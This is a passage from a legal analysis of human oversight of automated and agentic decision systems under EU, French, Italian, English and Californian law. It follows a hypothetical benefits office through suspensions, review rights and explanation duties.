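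In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reacting to an agent's actions cannot be enough. Having a person approve each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and looking for patterns afterwards is too late to prevent harms that build up over many steps. For example, a claimant might receive six letters in a fortnight, miss the deadline in the fourth and lose her payment, even though each letter looked reasonable on its own.

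They propose adding *anticipatory oversight*, in which people set the terms before the agent acts. The person responsible writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. For example, the office could forbid the agent from having more than one request open with the same claimant, or make it call an officer whenever two official records conflict. After the agent has acted, officers inspect its logs and justifications and revise the agenda. Like the French human guarantee, this concentrates supervision before and after use.

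Writing the agenda is harder than briefing a new caseworker. A caseworker learns the office's unstated aims from her training and colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she understands why a rule matters. Baum and colleagues think neither method works reliably with an AI agent, so the office must state its broader aims explicitly. Otherwise the agent could follow every narrow instruction and still fail in its main purpose of paying people what they are entitled to.

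The office may leave something out of the agenda, the agent may receive a poor translation of it or fail to comply, and the inspectors may overlook the result. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever set the agenda must answer for any resulting harm, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Their claim concerns moral responsibility, and a court would still apply the ordinary liability rules.

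Baum and colleagues suggest that anticipatory oversight is arguably in line with Article 14. Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, partly supports them because it calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. But an agenda alone would not satisfy the article, because somebody must still be able to override the agent in a particular situation and stop it. They accept this and present the agenda as an addition to live intervention.

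A good agenda would not take the agent's suspensions outside Article 22 of the GDPR either. The office could add a rule that the agent must hand over every suspension to an officer, but four officers would then have 2,000 decisions a day again, with a much longer file to read for each.

### Who decides what is "effective"

Article 14 does not specify how many wrong flags an officer must catch for oversight to be effective. A provider therefore cannot be sure it has done enough, and an authority that thinks the oversight is too weak has no figure to enforce. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and that effectiveness depends on a combination of technical, individual and contextual factors. Punzi and colleagues turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers, which help a provider find gaps but do not establish when it has done enough.

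The usual reply is that technical standards can supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards translate legal requirements, including human oversight, into technical specifications. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that conform to it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers could then follow the standard, and authorities could check systems against it.

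The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers many of the benefits office's problems. Its contents, as listed in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, include reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, all of which are switches. The only gate it lists is for remote biometric identification, where technical measures block identification outputs that nobody has reviewed. This supports Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14.

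A standard could set a pass mark for the planted-error test, such as requiring officers to catch 90 per cent of wrong flags at their normal workload. An office that received 200 wrong flags a day and caught exactly 90 per cent would pass while wrongly suspending 20 people every working day, or 4,400 in a year of 220 working days. The test can measure whether officers catch 90 per cent, but whether 4,400 wrongful suspensions a year are acceptable is a political question.

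The result would also depend on who took the test. A provider can test its screen on rested volunteers before the sale, but not on the four officers on a Friday afternoon. The British standards body BSI says in its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft is primarily intended for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. The deployer would need to repeat the test with its own staff and daily list. Standards can therefore partly answer the objection by making oversight measurable, but they need a legitimate source for the pass mark and a second test at the deployer's office.

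Standards bodies are an awkward choice for deciding how many wrongful suspensions are tolerable. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had told her office that it reviews each finished standard before citing it.

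The rush to finish the standards has made it harder for outsiders to influence them. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the standards, skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation on it goes well. They then leave the comments for the next version. If a claimants' group points out that a test is too easy, providers may be able to use that test for years before anyone corrects it.

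The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers providers' quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The regulatory database Digital Policy Alert lists 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. The human oversight standard is further behind; DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. A separate international guide to human oversight, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026, but it would create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if the EU adopted and cited it.

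### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply, partly because the standards are late. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed that date, citing delays to both the standards and the national authorities. The regulation is already law, unlike the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which belongs to a separate package. It leaves the wording of both articles of the AI Act unchanged.

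| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New software for benefits, recruitment or another listed high-risk use | From 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk system intended for public authorities | From a significant design change after the relevant date above, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
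| Other older high-risk system | Only after a significant design change from the relevant date above |

A benefits office that starts using its software in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while an office that buys a new product a month later would have to comply at once. A private company, such as a recruitment firm, may never have to meet Article 14 if it keeps its old software unchanged. According to the regulation's recital 39, even copies sold after the deadline are exempt from the new duties if the provider had already put the same type and model on the market and the design stays the same. Providers retrain their models regularly, so they and the authorities are likely to argue over when retraining counts as a significant design change.

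For regulated products, the Commission can also limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so the makers of the eye-screening tool do not yet know exactly which oversight rules they will have to follow.

The European Parliament and Council also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 has a stricter rule, that overseers must have the necessary competence and training, but it will not apply to a benefits office until December 2027 at the earliest.

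## Decisions the law reserves for a person

The AI Act's oversight duties let software take a decision as long as somebody can step in. Other laws go further and reserve certain decisions for a person. The strictest of these laws forbid using a machine's output as a ground for the decision, while the more common ones forbid using it as the only ground.

But if the person simply adopts the algorithm's output, the rule may change only who signs the letter. Each rule's value therefore depends on whether simply adopting the output breaks it, and on who could prove that it happened.

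### French courts and French offices

Article 47 of the French data protection law, which descends from the 1978 rule, is much stricter for courts than for public offices.

| Decision | Can an automated evaluation be one of the grounds? | Can it be the only ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling that assesses someone's conduct | Not if the processing evaluates aspects of their personality | No |
| Individual administrative decision | Yes | Yes, on conditions |
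| Reply to an administrative appeal | Yes | No |
| Significant decision by a private company | Yes | Only under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions |

The rule for courts omits the word "sole", which appears in the rule for other decisions. *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018) used the same contrast in a text on criminal justice data. A French judge who refuses parole because software rated the prisoner dangerous therefore breaks the rule, arguably even if she also weighed his behaviour in prison. But the rule covers only software that evaluates personality, so a program that calculates child maintenance from two incomes falls outside it.

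The prisoner's lawyer can prove a breach if the judge cites the score in her reasons. If the score influenced her but her reasons don't mention it, he has almost no evidence, because French judges deliberate in secret.

Public offices have had more freedom since 2018. The government argued that human intervention was not always necessary to protect people, for instance when calculating income tax, according to the Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the independent French institution that defends the rights of people who use public services. An office may now take an individual decision by algorithm alone if it meets four conditions:

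- It states in the decision that it used an algorithm, and explains the algorithm's main features on request.
- The person can appeal within the administration, and whoever answers may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm does not process sensitive data, such as health data.
- The office controls the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated that person.

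A French benefits officer who confirms all 500 of her flags therefore does not violate Article 47 if the office admits that the decisions are automated and meets these conditions. The law requires her to make the decision herself only if a condition is not met, as would happen with a disability benefit that depends on health data. Suspending that benefit would be unlawful if she confirmed the flag without thinking.

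The first condition is the easiest to enforce, because a claimant can check the letter for the statement, and an automated decision without it is void. If the letter states that an officer made the decision, she will find it much harder to check whether that is true.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, upheld this system in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC). The law's challengers had argued that an administration that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual cases. They also argued that a self-learning algorithm might apply rules that no official had set.

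The Council accepted that an office could assess a person's situation solely by algorithm, provided the algorithm applied rules and criteria the controller had defined in advance. In effect, this reserved rule-making for people.

Those advance choices can matter more than any later review. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective university institute, ranks applicants with its own formula, which compares a student's grades with the class average. The education ministry's standard tool uses only the grades. The Defender of Rights reports that in 2023, pupils from a scheme that widens access to higher education made up 19 per cent of those eligible under the institute's formula and 3 per cent under the ministry's. For students with grants, the shares were 12 and 5 per cent. An admissions officer who reviewed every file on the ministry's list would not have seen the files of the students it left out.

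The Council's reasoning also led it to limit self-learning systems. An office may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for an individual decision if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation. This does not ban all machine learning. If the benefits office trains its model on old investigations and then freezes it, the model cannot revise its own rules. If a statistician tests and approves a new version every month, the office can argue that it has validated each change. But a model that adjusts itself every night on the previous day's results could not be the sole basis for a decision.

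The duty to explain may exclude more systems than the rule on self-revision does. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposing the wording of this duty targeted algorithms that the administration no longer controls and cannot explain, and gave deep learning as an example. A frozen deep-learning model does not revise itself, but the office may still be unable to tell a claimant why she was flagged.

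The Council also held that an office cannot rely solely on an algorithm if explaining how it works would reveal a legally protected secret. The protected interests include the detection of offences. If an office refuses to explain its fraud model because fraudsters would learn to evade it, that is therefore a good reason why an officer must decide.

A claimant cannot tell from a letter whether the model changed overnight. She can ask a court to investigate, and the Council noted that a judge may require the administration to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. If the office has kept no record of which version flagged her, it will struggle to show that anyone had approved that version.

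### Admissions boards and a grade of zero

Where French law does require a person, the Defender of Rights holds that the intervention must be more than a "token gesture". Like WP251, its report does not count an unthinking click as intervention. It suggests requiring the official to take a positive step, such as doing the same task as the algorithm and choosing between the two results when they differ. That would make the official think, but it would also use up most of the time the algorithm was supposed to save.

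Universities using Parcoursup, France's national admissions system, may rank applicants with software, but the Constitutional Council has held that they cannot decide on an application solely by algorithm. An admissions board and then the head of the institution must assess the merits of each application. The Defender of Rights doubts that universities meet this standard in practice.

In 2018 one law degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne received 14,777 applications, and boards have about a month to rank them. One person reading 7.5 hours a day for 22 working days would have 40 seconds per application. Ten people could spend nearly seven minutes on each if they did nothing else that month. These figures don't prove that the board ignored anyone. However, a senator observed in 2019 that the algorithm at another Paris university had screened out a significant share of applications in a first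 ranking, without human involvement.

The Defender of Rights found firmer evidence in Affelnet, which allocates places in *lycées*, France's upper secondary schools. Officially, the algorithm and a committee only advise the regional education director, who makes the decision. In 2021, all of one girl's choices were rejected. Her parents, who knew her grades, asked for the information behind the decision and found that her school assessments were recorded as 0.000. The education authority said that such a figure could mean that a pupil was exempt or absent. Nobody had checked, and the authority supplied no information about what the committee had done. The Defender of Rights concluded that the decision was entirely automated, and that many others may have been too.

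This breach came to light because the error was absurd, the parents were persistent and a public body investigated. If the record had shown 11 instead of 14, the rejections might have looked plausible and the family might never have asked. The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms. It explains that people cannot see the process behind an outcome, so they complain about the outcome itself.

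Its main recommendation is to define human intervention through binding criteria, such as when the intervention happens and what the official considers beyond the algorithm's result. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had suggested drawing up non-binding criteria in 2014, but ten years later nobody had done so.

The Defender of Rights suggests a test from the legal scholar Liane Huttner for use if the state will not set criteria. Under this test, a result is "directly applicable" if it is clear, precise and complete enough to supply the whole content of the decision. The law would then treat the decision as fully automated, whoever signed it, so there would be no need to establish what the official was thinking. "Suspend this claimant's payment from Monday" would count as directly applicable, while "two income records conflict" would not.

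Under Huttner's test, it is much easier to prove that a decision was fully automated, since a court needs only the software's output. But if the software had recommended the suspension in full, the decision would count as fully automated, and therefore unlawful, even if a careful officer had spent an hour on the disability claim. An office could also evade the test by changing the output from "suspend" to "review suggested" while its officers went on suspending everyone on the list. The test would work best as a presumption that the office could rebut with evidence of what its officers did.

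### Airline passengers and Italian teachers

EU law sets a stricter review requirement for airline passengers' data. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to national police units, which check it against databases and risk criteria. Staff must individually review every positive match by non-automated means, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

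In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The risk criteria must be "pre-determined", which the court took to exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The court also warned that the opacity of AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which would deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* sets out both passages. The exclusion of self-learning systems resembles the French limit on self-revising algorithms, while the warning about opacity could apply even to a model that never changes after training, if nobody can explain its matches.

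An officer who passes on a match without examining it breaks this rule. The CJEU noted that in 2018 and 2019 staff had rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people whom the automated processing identified. Staff were therefore not rubber-stamping the matches, although the figure does not show whether they rejected the right ones.

When border police take a traveller aside, she cannot know whether anyone reviewed her match. The CJEU therefore required member states to set clear and precise rules for the review, with objective criteria that help staff check the match and detect any discrimination in the processing. The units must also document their work so that supervisors can check it. If the traveller goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, subject to limits for state security.

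Italian judges developed the principle themselves. Teachers had complained that the education ministry's software posted them to distant provinces while colleagues with lower scores got places nearer home. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm may not be the sole author of an administrative decision. The process must include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated result.

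"Capable" is a weak requirement, because a ministry could argue that an official who adopted every posting was still capable of refuting one. But the Council of State also held that people must be able to learn how the algorithm works, even if the software company wants to keep this confidential. It treated the impossibility of understanding how the ministry had assigned the posts as enough to make the procedure defective. This helped the teachers more than the rule about human involvement did, because they did not have to prove what any official had done.

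### What an English official must know before signing

English law has no general principle that an algorithm may not decide alone, but it has the *Tameside* duty of inquiry, which Huq would apply to AI systems as well as to the facts of a case.

In *Tameside*, Lord Diplock began by asking whether the minister had put the right question to himself. At the benefits office, the legal question is whether this claimant received money she was not entitled to. The model measures how closely her claim resembles earlier claims that were wrong. An officer who treats that resemblance as settling the legal question has arguably asked the wrong question, even if the model is accurate.

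The model's reliability depends on its training data, design and testing, as Huq notes. The officer or her managers should therefore know at least what the model was built to predict, which claimants' records it was trained on and how often its flags are wrong. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle in court if they cannot explain the source or quality of key inputs.

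In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that further inquiries may be sensible or desirable without being legally necessary. Failing to make them is unlawful only if the missing information is so central that its absence makes the decision irrational. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that relevant information matters more when an official has wider discretion.

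Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer, doubts that this standard is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because a system's reliability becomes more central the more an authority relies on it. Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new test, but Craig's closer review could catch an office that relies on one weak study to protect itself.

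The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides a possible test case. Since April 2026 its caseworkers have used an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the person who decides the claim. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (22 per cent) failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell whether a failed summary omitted an account of torture or got a date wrong. A decision-maker who knew of that failure rate and never opened the transcript would struggle to show that she had informed herself properly. But claimants are not told about the summary and cannot see it, so few would know to raise the point.

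Adopting a recommendation does not in itself breach *Tameside*, because a well-informed official may reasonably agree with it. Another English rule comes closer to reserving the decision for her, since it forbids an official to surrender a discretion that Parliament has given her to somebody else. In *Lavender* (1970), the High Court quashed a refusal of permission to extract gravel because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A court could likewise find that an official who always follows her software has surrendered her discretion.

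The claimant would have to prove that the official always followed the algorithm's output, and the official may sincerely deny this. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes automation bias as a decision shortcut, and an official who takes that shortcut can honestly believe that she considered the whole file. A log of which documents she opened is therefore more useful evidence than her witness statement.

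### Blocked accounts and dismissals

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 reserves decisions for a person more firmly than any of the rules for public offices. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of a person doing platform work, or any other decision that harms them equally, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule covers self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract.

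The rule covers temporary suspensions, which were part of the Dutch case against Uber. A platform that wants to block a driver at three in the morning needs someone on duty who can decide. This protects drivers against false fraud alerts, but a passenger's report of an assault also has to wait for a person to read it.

A court that reads Article 10 as a whole would probably want evidence that a person exercised judgement, as the Amsterdam appeal court did under the GDPR. On a literal reading, an employee who clicks through 300 proposed suspensions has taken 300 decisions. But the rest of the article requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from punishing them for doing so. These requirements would make little sense if a click were enough.

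The driver does not have that evidence, but the directive requires the platform to give her written reasons. Courts must also be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

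California's new law on dismissals requires less of the human reviewer but is stricter about proof. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Under the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

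The reviewer may corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce" the output *or* with other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 94 minutes. The reviewer sees the 94 idle minutes in the scanner log and confirms the dismissal. He has arguably done what the statute requires, even though the scanner's battery had failed and a colleague would have told him so. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis. That wording would have sent him to find out about the battery, but it is missing from the final law.

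If the reviewer in this example had adopted the recommendation without opening the log, the employer would have broken the rule, because the reviewer would have corroborated nothing. So the law forbids approving a recommendation without checking it, but the least demanding check may be lawful.

Amazon's past practice shows how little the California law might change. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon maintained that supervisors could override the system. About 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Under the California law, a supervisor would have to check each recommendation against some data, which might catch a recording error but would not change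 the productivity target.

The rule on proof is more useful. Once somebody has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. An employer with no record of what its reviewer looked at would have difficulty proving either. None of the French, Italian or English rules described here helps the person affected as much.

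However, an employer could argue that it does not have to prove anything about an ordinary dismissal. The clause takes effect when a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the duties themselves concern discipline and *termination*. "Deactivation" was used throughout the earlier version and seems to have been left in here by mistake. The better answer is that the legislature evidently meant to include termination, since the same sentence goes on to mention it.

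Employees also cannot bring these cases themselves, because the text gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and to public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 300 uncorroborated dismissals would cost an employer $150,000 if each counted as one violation. A court may also award punitive damages.

An employee who suspects a breach may not know enough to report it. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, partly because of its broad notice requirements, and SB 947 drops the advance notice that bill would have required. An employer now has to tell an employee about the system only after making a decision, and only if it relied primarily on the system. The statute does not define "primarily". An employer that describes the system's score as one factor among several will send no notice and assign no reviewer, and the employee may never learn that there was a score.

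## Human review after the decision

People sometimes have a right to *review on request*, which means having a human reconsider an automated decision after the system has made it. This is weaker than human involvement beforehand, because the harm may already have happened and nobody reviews the decision until the person asks.

An organisation cannot replace the right to human intervention with its own checks. The ICO's draft guidance says that spot checks do not count as human intervention because the person affected must initiate the review. A benefits office that rechecks a random sample of suspensions may well find more errors than one that waits for complaints, but it must still review the suspension of every claimant who asks.

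### What a person can demand

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions under the contract or consent exception | Human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a way to contest the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | The same, plus information about the decision |
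| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions that a platform takes or supports with an automated system, such as suspending a courier's account | An explanation, and a review with a written reply within two weeks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | An online platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account and so on | A complaint procedure that is not solely automated |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems | An explanation, but no review |

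Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the three rights in Article 22(3) are a minimum. If a statute authorises the automated decision, as it would at a benefits office, that statute has to supply the safeguards instead. The controller provides the human intervention, so the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision. Anyone who wants an outsider's view has to go to a court, a tribunal or a data protection authority.

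Article 22C also requires British controllers to tell people about each decision, even if they don't ask. According to the ICO, a general privacy notice is not enough, because people need to know what influenced the result in their own case. But Article 22C does not define human intervention. While the bill was in Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project warned in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill risked being a "missed opportunity" to clarify the safeguards.

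Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the police can withhold the usual safeguards if telling a suspect about an automated decision would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect therefore gets a review automatically, without knowing about the decision, whereas a benefits claimant has to ask for one.

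The Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform cannot refuse a review on the ground that an employee took the decision. This matters because the directive requires a person to decide on account suspensions. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets software remove a post but not decide the user's complaint alone. Qualified staff must supervise those decisions. Supervising requires less than deciding, so a platform might argue that one employee can supervise software that drafts thousands of replies a day. If she approves them unread, the decisions look solely automated, at least if courts read that phrase as they do under the GDPR.

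Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where EU law does not already provide that right. *Right to explanation*, a legal blog post, finds that this condition leaves Article 86 limited scope, because the GDPR already covers solely automated decisions. Article 86 should help most where an officer took part, since the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic does not cover those decisions. A claimant could use it to learn what role the flag played, then argue that the officer's 54 seconds were too little to count as human involvement and that she is entitled to a proper review under the GDPR.

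### Dun & Bradstreet: contesting a score

A claimant who doesn't know why her payments stopped can ask for a review, but she has little to tell the reviewer. In February 2025, the CJEU dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK asked the agency for meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had infringed the GDPR by failing to provide this information, or at least by failing to justify withholding it. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough.

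The information the agency gave CK was apparently wrong. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), the court's Advocate General (an independent adviser), in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it gave her a particularly high credit rating, while her real profile showed her as unable to afford even €10 a month. A human reviewer could hardly have helped her at that stage, since she would have been contesting a good score.

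An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula and the values that went into it. The expert added that CK would also need at least 25 comparable profiles of other people, with their identities left in, to check that the agency was telling the truth. Disclosing those profiles would have exposed people's finances, and the agency regarded its algorithm as a trade secret.

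The CJEU held that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be more useful. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) explains that the purpose of the description is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their point of view and contest the decision.

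An explanation of this kind from the benefits office might read: "We would have continued your payments if your employer had reported €1,400 for March instead of €4,200." The claimant then knows which payslip to send, which she could not have learned from the formula behind her score of 0.87.

A controller that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that national law may not deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

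Metikoš (2025) objects in *A Procedural Sedative* that controllers, who have an interest in avoiding blame, will write the explanations themselves, and that under the judgment people don't get the technical details they would need to check them. Different techniques can also produce contradictory explanations of the same model. He therefore writes that people have a right to an explanation, but not to an accurate one. This overstates the law, because an agency that describes something other than what it "actually applied" has not complied. But he has a point in practice. CK could tell that something was wrong because the rating flatly contradicted the refusal, and she would probably have missed a smaller discrepancy.

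Metikoš also expects controllers to use the trade secret procedure to delay, because data protection authorities are already overworked. CK's case supports him, since judges were still settling what the agency had to tell her more than five years after she won in Austria. Courts may move faster now that they have the CJEU's answer. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

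### The Dutch draft on explanations

In April 2026 the Dutch authority, the AP, published draft guidance on how to explain automated decisions and took comments until 26 May. It planned to publish the final version later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's programme entry for a workshop on the draft.

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines distinguish a general explanation of the process, which organisations normally give before a decision, from a specific explanation of one person's result. People typically have to request the specific explanation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). A Dutch claimant may therefore need to make one request to find out what went wrong and another to have it corrected, whereas a British office should send her the specific reasons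 with the decision.

The AP also wants explanations to be worded plainly. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) quotes the AP's example of a bad explanation, that a loan applicant "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". A better explanation is that the size of the loan counted most heavily against him.

Some models may be too opaque to explain. The AP knows of no technique that explains such models well enough for automated decisions, and says that an organisation must establish whether it can meet its duty before using one. The organisation also cannot rely on a language model's explanation of its own output. For example, a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 may add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but does not show how the model reached it.

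A good explanation can reveal a fault that a reviewer might miss. In a Finnish case that the AP cites, a man asked why a system had rejected his loan application and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A reviewer who checked only whether the bank had recorded his details correctly would have found nothing wrong.

A full explanation of a fraud-detection decision might help people to cheat. The AP therefore lets an organisation limit its explanation if it can show a concrete risk of manipulation, but the organisation may not withhold the explanation entirely. It must tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why, and that she can complain to the AP and go to court. The benefits office could perhaps withhold its threshold of 0.8, but it would struggle to justify withholding the employer's figure that led to the flag.

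Mike (2026) concludes that people need explanations to contest a decision, but that explanations are not enough without other safeguards, including genuine human oversight. Even with a perfect explanation, a claimant needs an official who can act on it.

### One claimant's fourteen weeks

Suppose the benefits office is British and suspends payments automatically. A claimant's employer reports three months' wages in one month, the model flags her overnight, and her payments stop on 2 April. A letter from the office reaches her on 7 April. If it gives the employer's figure, she can find her payslips and ask for a review on 9 April, but if it mentions only "an irregularity in your records", she may spend days guessing what to send.

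The office must act without undue delay and within a month, by 9 May. If the request is complex, the office can take two more months, as long as it tells her so by 9 May and explains why. A reply on 9 July, 98 days after her money stopped, could still be in time. Article 22C does not require the office to keep paying her while she waits, although ministers could add that safeguard by regulation.

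The reviewer needs much the same authority, training and time as someone who takes part before a decision, and he also needs to consider the claimant's new evidence. The ICO's draft says he should have the original data the system used and weigh it together with that evidence, and the office should record how he did so. If he only reruns the model on the employer's figure, it will flag her again. He should read the payslips before he looks at the score, so that he does not start from the suspension.

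He sees that the €4,200 was three months' pay and restores her payments. But the model runs every night, and the employer's figure is still in the database. Unless he can also correct the record or keep it from affecting her claim, the office may suspend her payments again the next morning, and she will have to start over.

If the office had believed that its officers decided the suspensions, it would have sent her no letter about automated decisions and offered her no review under Article 22C, and she might never have reached this stage. Many of the recruiters the ICO interviewed held the same belief about their own decisions, and according to Chambers they also did not realise what safeguards they owed applicants.

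### The people who do not ask

The main objection to review on request is that few people use it, so most errors stand. Some people don't know they can ask for a review. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that nearly two in five Dutch respondents to a survey for the Dutch data protection authority (AP) were unaware of their right to human intervention. Others may assume that the computer is right, or may be too busy trying to find rent money to request one.

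Nobody knows how large the problem is in Britain. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, finds no reliable count even of the people affected by automated decisions. The government's register of algorithmic tools typically omits how many cases each tool handles. Without those totals, no one can work out what share of people ask for a review. The Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but Articles 22 and 22C contain no similar duty.

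Even an office that keeps accurate review figures can easily misread them. Suppose 200 of its 2,000 daily suspensions are wrong, and 20 of those 200 people ask for a review, along with 30 people whose suspensions were correct. The reviewers decide all 50 cases correctly and reverse 20 suspensions, which leaves 180 people wrongly without money. A critic could cite the 40 per cent of reviews that the office lost, and the office could cite the one per cent of suspensions that it reversed, but the true error rate is 10 per cent.

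The low number of requests also keeps the reviewers' workload small. At ten minutes each, 50 reviews take a little over eight hours, slightly more than one officer's working day. If the office had to reconsider all 2,000 suspensions without waiting for a request, as the British police rule would require, it would need 45 officers, the same number as for a proper review before payments stop.

Defenders of review on request can answer that a few complaints may expose a fault that affects many people. If, as in the earlier sampling example, 80 of the 200 errors come from one employer's records and a tenth of the people affected complain, the reviewers will see eight similar cases in one day. If the office then reopens every suspension that involves that employer, 72 people who never complained will get their money back, but the other 108 who stayed silent will not, because their errors have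 nothing in common.

But the office may reverse the eight and do nothing more, and the law does little to prevent this. The ICO's draft tells controllers to monitor the outcomes of reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault that they "may need to resolve". It does not tell them to go back to people who did not complain. The Platform Work Directive is firmer, requiring a platform whose decision infringed a worker's rights to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing or abandoning the system. Those steps do not help a driver whom the same fault has already suspended.

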